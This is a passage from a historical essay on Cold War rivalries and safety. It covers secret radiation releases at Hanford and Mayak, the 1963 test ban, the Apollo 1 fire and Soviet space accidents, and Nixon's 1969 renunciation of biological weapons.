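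One of the releases, the Green Run, took place on 3 December 1949 at Hanford, a plutonium factory in Washington state. The Air Force wanted to test instruments that might detect and measure Soviet plutonium production, but Hanford's normal emissions had become too low for a good test. Its operators usually let uranium fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it, so that most of the radioactive iodine decayed. This time they waited only 16 days and did not use the scrubbers that normally removed about 90 per cent of the iodine. Roughly 8,000 curies of radioactivity went up the chimney. The scientist in charge went ahead even though the weather was unsuitable for the test. ACHRE reports readings on local vegetation up to 400 times the limit for permanent contamination.

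The Green Run is a clear case of officials suspending a working safeguard because of a rival. They needed only the security argument, and they never had to persuade the public because they kept the Green Run secret. Its benefit is doubtful because the Air Force's classified histories of atomic intelligence don't mention it, and a 1952 AEC report on detection methods relied instead on Hanford's routine surveys.

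ACHRE accepted that the purpose of the Green Run had to be secret, but found that officials often withheld information for other reasons. In 1947 the AEC kept wartime experiments secret, including injections of plutonium into hospital patients, because disclosure might have "adverse effects on public opinion" and lead to "legal suits". ACHRE found that AEC officials publicly maintained that only national security justified secrecy, while privately citing public relations and liability. Mark Goodman, who studied the releases, writes that the AEC's insurance branch gained a formal role in deciding what to declassify.

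National security explains less about why researchers did not get patients' consent. In the 1940s and 1950s doctors commonly used patients as research subjects without their knowledge. Most of the radiation experiments aimed to advance medicine, so many would probably have taken place without a Soviet rival. The rivalry's effect is easier to see in how soldiers were treated. The AEC limited its own test workers to 3 roentgens in 13 weeks, but ACHRE found that the AEC and the Pentagon departed from that standard for troops on exercises in Nevada. Miners who dug uranium for weapons breathed radon at levels known to be dangerous, and at least several hundred died of lung cancer. The government studied the miners but did not require mine owners to ventilate the mines, although doing so would have revealed no secrets.

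Most of the human radiation experiments used small doses that were unlikely to hurt anyone. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's conclusion that the radiation had probably done less damage than the secrecy and later dishonesty.

### Mayak and the question of openness

The Soviet Union made its first plutonium at Mayak, a complex in the southern Urals that began operating in 1948. Between 1949 and 1956 Mayak discharged about 2.75 million curies of liquid waste into the Techa, a small river where villagers fished, washed and drew drinking water. About 28,000 people lived along its banks. The authorities eventually moved around 7,500 of them, generally without explaining the danger.

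On 29 September 1957 the cooling system of a waste tank at Mayak failed and the tank exploded, releasing about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Most of it fell close by, but a tenth drifted across the countryside, and officials evacuated more than 10,000 people over the next two years. The accident is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because Mayak's own town was a state secret. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described the disaster in the British press in 1976, and the Soviet government acknowledged it in 1989.

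Nothing the United States is known to have done to its own civilians was as bad as the contamination of the Techa River and the Kyshtym accident combined. Open institutions don't explain this difference very well, because the American government kept the Green Run secret for 36 years, and the Soviet government hid Kyshtym for 32. The CIA also had reports of the Soviet accident within a few years and did not publish them. At Hanford, where wartime production had released nearly 685,000 curies of iodine, daily emissions fell a thousandfold by 1949. That improvement owed much to safety specialists and AEC advisers, who thought wartime risks were no longer justified, and the public knew almost nothing about it.

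Openness mattered more where people could see what was happening, and nobody could hide a flash visible from Las Vegas or a fishing crew with burns. At the February 1955 meeting, Strauss admitted that he had always been frightened of an accident that would "set us back with the public". That fear probably made the Nevada tests safer, and Soviet officials had much less reason to feel it. American institutions seem to have limited the harm from fallout, but secrecy largely prevented them from limiting harm at Hanford. The Clinton administration's *Building public trust* made the point that citizens cannot control a government democratically without information about what it is doing.

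### Counting the victims

Fallout also gave opponents of testing a moral argument that did not depend on which country was better. In 1957 the American chemist Linus Pauling began collecting scientists' signatures on an appeal for an international agreement to stop all nuclear tests. The appeal stated that each test added to the radiation burden of people everywhere and would damage the health of children not yet born. In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations more than 9,000 signatures from over 40 countries, including the Soviet Union. A Senate subcommittee on internal security summoned him in 1960 and demanded the names of those who had helped collect the signatures. Pauling refused, saying he feared reprisals against them.

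In 1958 Andrei Sakharov, then still designing Soviet hydrogen bombs, estimated that nuclear tests would eventually cause about 10,000 deaths per megaton. At that rate, the Bravo test alone would kill 150,000 people. He assumed that even the smallest dose causes a proportionate amount of harm, and he added up tiny risks over thousands of years and a growing population. Roughly two-thirds of the deaths would come from carbon-14, which forms when neutrons from a bomb hit nitrogen in the air, stays radioactive for thousands of years and enters every living body. Edward Teller and others were promoting "clean" bombs, which would get more of their energy from fusion and leave less fallout, but Sakharov pointed out that these would produce carbon-14 too.

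Teller and a colleague argued the same year that worldwide fallout was about as dangerous to an individual as being an ounce overweight. That does not contradict Sakharov, because a risk too small for any one person to notice can still kill many people when billions share it. Researchers still dispute whether very low doses cause any harm at all, although regulators generally assume that they do. Sakharov also objected that the victims would be anonymous and could not defend themselves.

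Nikita Khrushchev approved the publication of Sakharov's work, which suited him because the Soviet Union had just announced a halt to its own tests. It is hard to tell from this episode whether Sakharov's values or his government's interests mattered more, because the two were aligned in 1958 and did not diverge until 1961.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The Soviet announcement on 31 March 1958 came just after Moscow finished a large series of tests and before the United States began one. That summer, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva and concluded that a network of about 180 control posts could detect most explosions down to 5 kilotons. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend testing for a year from 31 October if Moscow did the same. Both sides rushed to finish their tests before that date, and the Soviet Union conducted two more in early November before stopping.

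The moratorium was reciprocal restraint without a treaty or inspectors. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. American scientists ran some tiny experiments, with nuclear yields of less than a pound of TNT, which they did not count as tests. Otherwise the three powers kept to the moratorium for almost three years. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960.

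In July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that testing would resume. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that this would favour the United States and endanger the test-ban talks. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the other guests at a banquet, telling him to leave politics to the politicians. The Soviet Union announced its decision on 30 August and tested two days later. By early November it had conducted more than 50 tests, including a 50-megaton explosion, the largest ever. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks of the first Soviet test and atmospheric testing the following April.

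The Joint Chiefs had predicted something like this in 1954. Moscow had prepared in secret while its diplomats were still negotiating, which gave it a head start. But the suspension had kept the three powers from adding fallout for 34 months, and the Soviet head start did not overturn the nuclear balance. Many Americans concluded that they should not accept another halt that rested on a promise alone.

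### Kennedy's speech

On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy gave a speech about peace at American University in Washington. He stood by the usual criticism of the Soviet system, calling communism "profoundly repugnant" as a denial of personal freedom and dignity. But he said that no government was so evil that "its people must be considered as lacking in virtue", and he praised the Russians' achievements and acknowledged their suffering in the war. He also asked Americans to re-examine their own attitudes, and said that both peoples breathed the same air and cherished their children's future.

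Kennedy then announced that American, British and Soviet negotiators would soon meet in Moscow. He also said that, as a unilateral first step, the United States would hold no more tests in the atmosphere as long as other states held none either.

Kennedy's speech cannot have caused the talks, because Khrushchev had agreed to them just before it. The United States and Britain had already offered the same terms, a ban on all but underground tests, in August 1962, and the Soviet Union had turned them down. Since then the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and the Soviet quarrel with China had worsened. Kennedy's tone may still have made agreement easier. Soviet newspapers printed the full text of the speech, and Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that it was the best by a president since Roosevelt.

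### What the treaty covered

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, negotiated in only ten days and signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. An underground explosion violates the treaty only if radioactive debris leaves the territory of the state that conducted the test.

The treaty contains no inspections because each side could verify compliance from outside the other's territory. American aircraft had collected debris from the first Soviet bomb in 1949. Underwater microphones could pick up explosions at sea, and the United States was about to launch satellites that could detect tests in space. Underground tests were harder to identify because they shake the ground much as small earthquakes do, and a country might muffle one by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. To settle doubtful cases, the United States wanted at least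 seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. Khrushchev, who suspected spying, would accept no more than three, and later withdrew that offer.

Debris that travelled far enough to harm bystanders also revealed that a test had taken place. By banning tests that spread such debris, the negotiators could satisfy both people who cared about health and people who distrusted Moscow, without deciding which concern mattered more.

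The treaty has no end date, but a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. If one side had cheated, the other could therefore have lawfully resumed testing three months after giving notice.

### The Senate debate

Ratification needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In a televised address in July, Kennedy spoke of children with cancer in their bones and said that even one lost life or malformed baby should concern everyone. He said the treaty was especially for children and grandchildren, who had "no lobby here in Washington". The Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, who had been sceptical, said he would not want his tombstone to record that he had known what happened at Hiroshima but had not taken a first step.

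Opponents of the treaty spoke of liberty and patriotism. Senator Barry Goldwater said that if voting for his country and against the treaty meant political suicide, he would commit it gladly. Others listed agreements that Moscow had broken and doubted that a free country could trust a communist one to keep its word. Teller made a more technical case when he testified on 20 August. He believed that the Soviet Union had learned things about missile defence from its 1961 and 1962 tests, and that the treaty would stop the United States from learning them too.

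Kennedy's supporters did not dispute that the Soviet government was untrustworthy, but they argued that the treaty did not require trust. This made the moral argument against it much weaker. The administration answered Teller's remaining objection by accepting four conditions from the Joint Chiefs. The United States would keep up a vigorous underground test programme, maintain its weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests and improve its ability to detect tests. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Concern for children helped create the demand for a ban, but the conditions probably did more to win over hesitant senators.

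### Testing moves underground

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere, and the fallout diminished. Tests had nearly doubled the carbon-14 in the air of the northern hemisphere by the mid-1960s, and the level has declined since. France kept testing above ground until 1974 and China until 1980, as neither had signed the test ban.

The treaty did much less to slow weapons development. The United States then held roughly 700 underground tests and the Soviet Union nearly 500. Some leaked, most notably Baneberry, a Nevada test in December 1970 that broke through the surface and released a radioactive cloud. In 1974 the two governments agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but that treaty stalled in the Senate amid arguments about Soviet cheating, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts.

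In 1996 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a treaty banning all nuclear tests. It has 179 ratifications but is still not in force, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), and Moscow blames Washington for this. The largest nuclear powers have voluntarily refrained from testing since the 1990s. In late 2025 President Trump ordered American tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, though *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) found it unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports that specialists expected other states to follow if the United States resumed full tests, and that testing would help those states catch up.

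Underground nuclear tests remain difficult to detect. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the agency responsible for American warheads, set off conventional explosives beneath the Nevada desert to improve its ability to recognise small nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026) explains in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the experiment imitated a muffled nuclear test, amid allegations that China is conducting such tests in secret.

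## The space race: deadlines and crew safety

In the race to the Moon, most of the danger fell on volunteers, whereas nuclear fallout had harmed bystanders who never agreed to the risk. The losing side would forfeit prestige rather than security, so fear of what a victorious rival might do was much weaker than in the nuclear race. Claims about which society was better were nonetheless widespread. Soviet leaders presented Sputnik and Yuri Gagarin's flight as proof that socialism worked, and American leaders worried that other countries would believe them.

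### How the contest acquired a date

Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961. Eight days later, just after the CIA-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had failed, Kennedy (1961) asked Lyndon Johnson in *Memorandum for Vice President* whether the United States could beat the Soviets to a space laboratory, a trip around the Moon or a Moon landing. He wanted any project that "promises dramatic results in which we could win". He also asked whether people were working 24 hours a day and, if not, why not. He did not mention freedom or crew safety.

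Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, replied that other nations would tend to side with the likely world leader "regardless of their appreciation of our idealistic values". He thought better values would not win allies by themselves, which separates prestige from the moral claim unusually clearly. He also called for every practical precaution to protect the people who flew.

The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun told Johnson that a Moon landing was the best target. The Soviets could already put several people into orbit, but landing a crew and bringing it home required a rocket about ten times as powerful as theirs, which neither country had. The Moon was attractive largely because it was a spectacular goal that the United States had a good chance of reaching first.

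NASA had previously planned a landing between 1970 and 1975. Dryden, in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, wrote that a faster programme might achieve one in 1967 but would raise the ten-year cost from $22.3 billion to $33.7 billion, largely because of the shorter schedule. The year 1967 was also the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution, and *The NASA Position* reports some evidence that American leaders chose 1967 as the target because they expected the Soviets to celebrate with something spectacular in space. NASA's administrator, James Webb, asked for two more years to deal with unexpected problems, so Kennedy promised a landing by the end of the decade.

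On 25 May 1961, Kennedy announced to Congress the goal of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely. He placed it in a worldwide battle "between freedom and tyranny", according to the text published by NASA. Because the goal included a safe return, a landing would not have met it if the crew died on the Moon.

Kennedy (1962) made a fuller moral argument at Rice University in Houston that September. Space science "has no conscience of its own", he said, and only American pre-eminence would let the country help decide whether space became "a sea of peace or a new terrifying theater of war". This is moral-superiority framing, but the step from pre-eminence to peace is weak. Reaching the Moon first gives a country little power over what others put into orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with part of that problem in the Outer Space Treaty of January 1967, which bans nuclear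 weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon. American strength in space may have encouraged the Soviet Union to sign, but nobody had yet landed on the Moon.

Kennedy did not always treat American victory as essential. In September 1963, three months after his speech about peace at American University, he proposed at the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. He would probably not have offered to share the achievement if he had believed that peace in space depended on the United States getting there first.

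### What the date changed

In November 1962 Brainerd Holmes, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programme, wanted extra money to land sooner. At a secretly recorded White House meeting, Kennedy told Webb that everything NASA did should be tied to reaching the Moon "ahead of the Russians" (The Christian Science Monitor, *JFK White House recordings*). He also said, "I am not that interested in space" (Literary Hub, *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo*). Webb wanted a broader programme that included science, and in a letter on 30 November he used the language of pre-eminence to argue for it and resist a tighter schedule. The introduction to the letter published by NASA (1962) says that the letter ended talk of an earlier landing and made "preeminence in space" the agency's watchword.

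The existing deadline still changed the engineering. In 1963 George Mueller, who replaced Holmes, abandoned the plan to test the Saturn V rocket one stage at a time and decided to test all three stages together on its first flight. Von Braun's more cautious engineers were alarmed, but the flight succeeded on 9 November 1967. It carried no crew, as NASA notes, so Mueller saved time by risking expensive hardware rather than lives.

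Mueller also had a financial reason to hurry. *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft, describes him warning Congress and budget officials that a slower programme would have to pay its workers for longer. This argument would have applied even if the Soviet Union had given up on the Moon. He did not want to sacrifice reliability or quality for speed.

Keith Glennan, NASA's first administrator, criticised the rushed, "crash" nature of Apollo in 1963, according to a diary published by NASA (2023). He later admitted that his conservatism had clouded his view, and said the landing had thrilled him.

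### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, the day the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature, astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown at Cape Kennedy. Their rocket contained no fuel, and the organisations responsible had not identified the test as hazardous. The cabin held pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, a little above normal air pressure and more than three times the pressure planned for flight. It also contained plenty of material, including nylon netting and Velcro, that burns slowly in air but can burn very fast in so much oxygen.

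NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board* (1967) concluded that an electrical arc had probably started the fire, though the investigators could not identify the exact source. The inner hatch opened inward, and the rising pressure held it shut. About 15 seconds after the crew first reported a fire, the cabin burst. The three men died from breathing toxic gases. No fire, rescue or medical team was standing by.

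Haste does not explain all of this, because the pure oxygen and the inward-opening hatch each guarded against one danger while increasing the danger from fire. NASA had used pure oxygen in its Mercury and Gemini spacecraft without a fire, and adding a second gas would have required equipment that could itself fail and suffocate a crew. An inward-opening hatch could not fly open by accident, as the hatch on Grissom's Mercury capsule had after it landed in the sea in 1961.

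In September 1966 Hilliard Paige, an executive at General Electric, wrote to warn NASA's Apollo spacecraft manager about the risk of fire in pure oxygen. A better-known warning came from General Samuel Phillips, the programme's director, who reviewed the work of North American Aviation, the company building the spacecraft. He sent his findings to its president, Lee Atwood, with a letter dated 19 December 1965. Webb apparently did not know about the report, according to NASA (1965).

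The Phillips report criticised the company's poor management, but it also put pressure on the company to catch up, which makes it a less straightforward safety warning than it may seem. Its introduction, reproduced by NASA, gives the company's "continual failure" to make the progress that Apollo required as the reason for the review. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, which displays a Senate memo about the report, considers the report to have had little direct bearing on the fire.

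None of the review board's 11 findings blames the schedule. The board thought the Apollo team had been so absorbed in the difficulties of space travel that it neglected "mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety". Yet many of the details in NASA's report suggest hurry:

- The company delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders unfinished, and 623 more orders followed.
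- Staff received 209 pages of revised test procedures the evening before the test and four more that morning.
- Managers agreed orally to go ahead without completing and signing the required list of conditions.
- Investigators found poor wiring and a wrench socket left inside the spacecraft.

The board decided that the late revisions had not contributed to the accident, although they had kept staff from learning the procedure properly. It attributed the wider problems to management and to poor relations between NASA's centres and the contractor. That may be right, but a launch planned for 21 February must have made it harder to stop and finish the work. Six of the board's eight members worked for NASA, including the director of engineering at the centre that managed the spacecraft. They were better placed to find technical faults than to question a deadline set by a president.

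### Twenty months without a crew

NASA did not fly a crew again until 11 October 1968. In the meantime, engineers fitted a hatch that opened outward within seconds, replaced or shielded flammable materials, and protected the wiring and plumbing. They tested the new design by setting fires in a full-size model. The cabin now held a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen on the launch pad, which was replaced with low-pressure oxygen during the flight.

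| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | Fire kills the Apollo 1 crew | |
| April 1967 | | Soyuz 1 crashes, killing Vladimir Komarov |
| November 1967 | Saturn V flies without a crew | |
| September 1968 | | Zond 5 carries tortoises around the Moon and back |
| October 1968 | Apollo 7 flies with a crew | Soyuz 3 flies with one cosmonaut |
| December 1968 | Apollo 8 carries a crew around the Moon | |
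| February 1969 | | The first N1 Moon rocket fails in flight |
| July 1969 | Apollo 11 lands on the Moon | The second N1 explodes at launch, before Apollo 11 |

The United States won the race despite the pause. Work on the rocket and lunar lander continued, the deadline still had some margin, and the Soviet Union soon had a fatal accident of its own. The Soviet government did not formally commit to a crewed landing until August 1964, so for three years the United States had been racing a rival with no approved plan for one. As with the missile gap, the Soviet Union was further behind than many Americans feared.

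When NASA stopped flying crews, it could not know that the Soviets would stop too, so the pause was unilateral restraint. It shows that a leading country can withstand a long delay even during a bitter rivalry. It is weaker evidence about a close race in which the rival keeps going or the winner gains lasting power.

NASA also returned to taking some large risks fairly quickly after the fire. In April 1968 the second uncrewed Saturn V lost two engines in flight. The lunar lander was running late, so managers decided that August to send Apollo 8 around the Moon without it, on the first Saturn V to carry people. American intelligence about a possible Soviet flight around the Moon made the plan more attractive. Engineers worked on the rocket's faults before the launch, and the mission succeeded.

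### What is known about the Soviet accidents

In April 1961 von Braun warned Johnson that the Soviets might send one man around the Moon early by flying without the abort and safe-return capability that NASA required. The Soviet Union never made that flight. Later evidence shows that Soviet managers accepted dangerous shortcuts on other projects, although the sources vary in quality.

In October 1960, an R-16 missile exploded on its launch pad at Baikonur while people were working around it. Counts of the dead range from about 75 to well over 100, and include Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces. The Soviet government said he had died in a plane crash, and the Soviet press did not describe the disaster until 1989. According to documents and survivors' accounts, technicians were repairing the fuelled missile when an electrical fault started its second-stage engine,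 and there was pressure to launch before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November. The R-16 was a weapon meant to reach the United States, so this accident belongs mainly to the military race.

In October 1964, three cosmonauts flew on Voskhod 1 in a capsule adapted from one built for a single person. They had no pressure suits or ejection seats, and no way to escape a rocket failure early in the launch. The absence of suits is certain because Soviet officials publicly promoted it as a sign of comfort and progress. Konstantin Feoktistov, an engineer who helped adapt the capsule and flew in it, later explained that there was not enough room for suits. The diaries of General Nikolai Kamanin, who oversaw cosmonaut training, are valuable because he wrote them at the time, though the air force was often at odds with the spacecraft's designers. The popular story that Khrushchev personally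 demanded a three-man crew to beat the American two-man Gemini is less certain because it rests largely on second-hand accounts.

Vladimir Komarov died in April 1967 when the parachutes on Soyuz 1 failed. The Soviet government announced his death and blamed tangled parachute lines, but did not reveal that all three earlier attempts to fly the spacecraft without a crew had gone badly. Kamanin's diaries and the memoirs of the engineer Boris Chertok support this account. A more dramatic version, in which Yuri Gagarin helped compile a list of 203 faults and Komarov flew to save Gagarin's life, comes mainly from one former KGB officer's recollections, and historians have found good reasons to doubt it.

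Voskhod 1 is the clearest case of giving up crew protection for a visible first. Soyuz 1 also suggests unwise haste, even if the legend about it is set aside. These cases partly support the American belief that Moscow was more reckless, but they don't show that NASA had to be reckless too. The Gemini crews who followed Voskhod 1 still had pressure suits and ejection seats.

### Separating prestige from the moral claim

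Kennedy's private remarks show much more interest in winning than in deciding who would govern space. By 1963 he worried that going to the Moon would look like a "stunt" unless the programme had a military use, according to a recording released by the JFK Library (2011). He was looking for a security argument for a project he had already presented as a contest between freedom and tyranny.

Still, prestige was partly tied to values. Webb and Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told Johnson in May 1961 that achievements in space were a major part of the competition between the American and Soviet systems. They recommended projects for prestige even if the scientific, commercial or military benefits were marginal. If people treat a rocket as evidence about a whole society, its technical failure embarrasses that society too. The moral claim probably helped persuade Congress to pay for Apollo and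 made a visible defeat more painful.

Once the date was set, engineers could feel pressure to meet it without thinking about communism. Contracts, budgets and launch windows depended on it, and after Kennedy's assassination many people saw meeting it as a tribute to him. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a presidential commission found that pressure to fly more often had contributed to the disaster. Investigators of the 2003 Columbia accident found pressure to meet a construction date for the International Space Station. NASA could neglect warnings to protect a schedule even on a project it shared with Russia, its old rival.

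The claim of moral superiority had at most an indirect effect on the Apollo 1 fire. It helped create a demanding programme, but nobody appears to have approved the oxygen test on the grounds that Soviet values were worse. The evidence links the fire more closely to design choices, poor management and a crowded launch schedule.

### The value of an open programme

American leaders also claimed that their space programme was more open. Its openness was partly a choice and partly a practical necessity. At a meeting with Johnson on 3 May 1961, Frank Stanton, the president of CBS, complained about working in a "goldfish bowl" and thought it was sometimes better to keep quiet about failures. A budget official answered that frankness would prepare the public for them. Hugh Dryden pointed out that photographers with long lenses could watch Cape Canaveral anyway. Later that month Kennedy told Congress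 that flying in full view of the world added to the risk, but also to the country's stature when a flight succeeded.

After the fire, openness worked mainly because people outside NASA insisted on it. *Chariots for Apollo* recounts that Congress at first waited for the agency's own board to finish, and that reporters doubted the full story would come out. Jules Bergman of ABC News privately urged the Senate space committee to read the Phillips report, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. The U.S. Senate questioned Atwood in public, and its committee's final report, excerpted by NASA (1968), recorded the company's problems with schedule, cost and performance. Senator Walter Mondale went further and accused NASA of a lack of candour.

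This scrutiny revealed facts about management that the review board had left out, but it may not have produced a better technical investigation. The Soviet commission on Soyuz 1 also found that the parachute system had failed, and Soviet crews stayed on the ground for 18 months. The largest difference was that outsiders could read the American findings, argue with them and embarrass the people responsible.

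Soviet secrecy kept one relevant accident from NASA. In March 1961 a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died after a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber. Moscow did not acknowledge the accident until 1986. NASA had not drawn the necessary lesson from fires in American test chambers before 1967, so it seems doubtful that news of Bondarenko's death could have prevented the Apollo 1 fire, although some people have suggested it could have.

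Openness had less effect on a danger that most people could not inspect. Scientists could not rule out that astronauts would bring harmful microbes back from the Moon. Carl Sagan warned in 1962 that such microbes might destroy life on Earth. Most scientists dismissed the idea, but no politician would publicly accept even a remote risk, according to Prologue Magazine. NASA built a special laboratory in Houston to quarantine crews and rocks. In 1965 a NASA official wrote that the agency had a moral obligation to prevent contamination, even if doing so changed the mission's weight, cost or schedule.

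The historian Dagomar Degroot found that NASA's lunar quarantine was much weaker than the agency told the public. Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck* reports that scientists at a 1964 conference had agreed that quarantine was necessary but would probably fail to contain a microbe. Tests and inspections later found glove boxes and sterilisers that cracked, leaked or flooded. After Apollo 11 returned, 24 workers were exposed to lunar material and had to enter quarantine. Degroot concluded that the system looked successful "only because it was not needed".

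The largest gap in the quarantine came before the astronauts reached the laboratory. Their capsule let air out as it descended, and they opened the hatch in the Pacific. NASA had considered keeping the capsule sealed, but feared that the crew might suffocate or drown. It chose to avoid a clear danger to three people at the risk of a very unlikely danger to everyone else, and fear of the Soviets does not explain that choice. The deadline had more effect on the laboratory, which had little time to fix its faults before the first crew returned.

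The public knew something about the splashdown problem. Before the astronauts came home, Time's *Is the Earth Safe From Lunar Contamination?* described it as a major gap. But the leaks inside the laboratory were largely hidden, and NASA kept assuring people that it could protect the Earth.

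## Biological weapons: American renunciation and Soviet deception

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. About two years later Soviet leaders secretly approved a huge expansion of their own programme, and within months they signed a treaty banning such weapons. The episode supports critics of unilateral restraint less clearly than it first appears to, because Nixon's decision did not depend on trusting Moscow, and the weapons he gave up may not have been worth keeping.

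### The review of 1969

After 25 years of effort, the American programme had "finally reached fruition" by the time Nixon ended it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* lists a stockpile of two lethal germs, three incapacitating ones, and two toxins (poisons made by living things). The Army had loaded them into bomblets and spray tanks.

The review that ended the American biological weapons programme began in April 1969. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird expected growing criticism of chemical and biological weapons, so he asked Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for a study. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, writes that the Vietnam War was increasing public hostility to these weapons. In May Kissinger ordered officials to examine the foreign threat, how useful the weapons were, and whether to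 ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits using them in war.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, sent his former colleague Kissinger papers arguing that biological weapons were very risky and of little use. Meselson also thought that a country with nuclear weapons had nothing to gain by pioneering a cheap method of mass killing that poorer countries could copy. This argument rested on American security and held however bad the Soviet government was.

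The president's science advisers also recommended renouncing the weapons and destroying the stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, who had sat on the committee that opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, pressed their case in October. He wanted Nixon to publicise the decision widely to overcome the "skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" that earlier American policy had caused.

By mid-November Laird wanted to keep only defensive research and enough testing to avoid being surprised by a new technology, and State Department officials advised their secretary to support him. Time's *Defense* reported that the Pentagon had insisted on developing the weapons to match the Soviet Union, and that Nixon had rebuffed the generals. Nixon therefore heard the security argument for matching a rival and rejected it. It is hard to tell how much he knew about Soviet weapons. The U.S. State Department's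 *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a list of declassified papers, notes that the CIA director's briefing on them for the decisive meeting remains unpublished.

Nixon (1969) warned that biological weapons might cause global epidemics and harm future generations. He said that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction" and hoped that the American example would contribute to peace. This moral language came at the end of a review that had focused mostly on the weapons' usefulness.

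Nixon's decision to keep chemical weapons is the best evidence that usefulness mattered more than horror when he renounced biological ones. He renounced only the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, his formal order published by the U.S. State Department, let the country keep chemical weapons to deter chemical attacks and retaliate against them. Gas had killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, so a decision based purely on revulsion would probably have covered chemical weapons too.

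Revulsion still produced the criticism that worried Laird and made a renunciation worth announcing. In December Laird told colleagues to stop speaking of "chemical and biological warfare" together, partly for the "potential humanitarian dividends" of separating them. Nixon also wanted political credit. The day after the announcement he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved it, which he thought would give the liberals among them something to think about.

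In 1949, the committee majority argued that existing weapons were enough to respond to a Soviet hydrogen bomb, but Truman overruled them. Much the same argument succeeded against biological weapons in 1969, when the defence secretary backed it and few people outside the armed forces favoured the weapons.

### Toxins and the treaty

Nixon's announcement left unclear whether it covered toxins, which are chemicals but come from living organisms. Wampler summarises a December 1969 memorandum listing 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating toxin, and small research samples of shellfish poison and snake venom. The Joint Chiefs thought only the incapacitating toxin deserved further work. But producing either of the main toxins meant growing bacteria in the kind of facility Nixon had just promised to give up. In January 1970 Meselson circulated "What Policy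 for Toxins?", which the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists among the key documents. Nixon renounced toxins the following month.

The military destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, but in 1975 Senate investigators found that the CIA had kept a small collection, including 100 grams of anthrax, in breach of Nixon's order.

Britain had meanwhile proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union at first objected to separating them from chemical weapons but agreed in 1971. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the two superpowers then negotiated the final text and removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, prohibits countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring these weapons, but allows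 work for peaceful or protective purposes. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The 1963 test ban worked without inspectors because nuclear explosions in the open air can be detected from a distance. Biological weapons production is harder to detect, because a tank growing anthrax for a weapon looks much like one growing it for a vaccine, and nothing leaves the building unless there is an accident. The Biological Weapons Convention formally made American restraint reciprocal, but the United States had no reliable way to check that the Soviet Union was complying. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, so it lost little by signing even if the Soviet Union cheated, which probably made a treaty without verification easier to accept.

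Later attempts to strengthen the treaty failed. In 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected a protocol that would have added monitoring, because it doubted that monitoring would catch cheats and wanted to protect defensive research and commercial secrets. In 2022 Russia took accusations against Ukraine to the Security Council. Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* reports that an earlier meeting that Russia called under the convention ended without consensus, though most participating countries rejected the accusations as baseless.

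### How the Soviet programme grew

The Soviet biological weapons programme began in 1928, long before the American one. By the late 1960s it was stagnating, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the programme, said the military command considered closing it. Many officers believed nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary, and Zilinskas thinks Nixon's renunciation may have strengthened their case.

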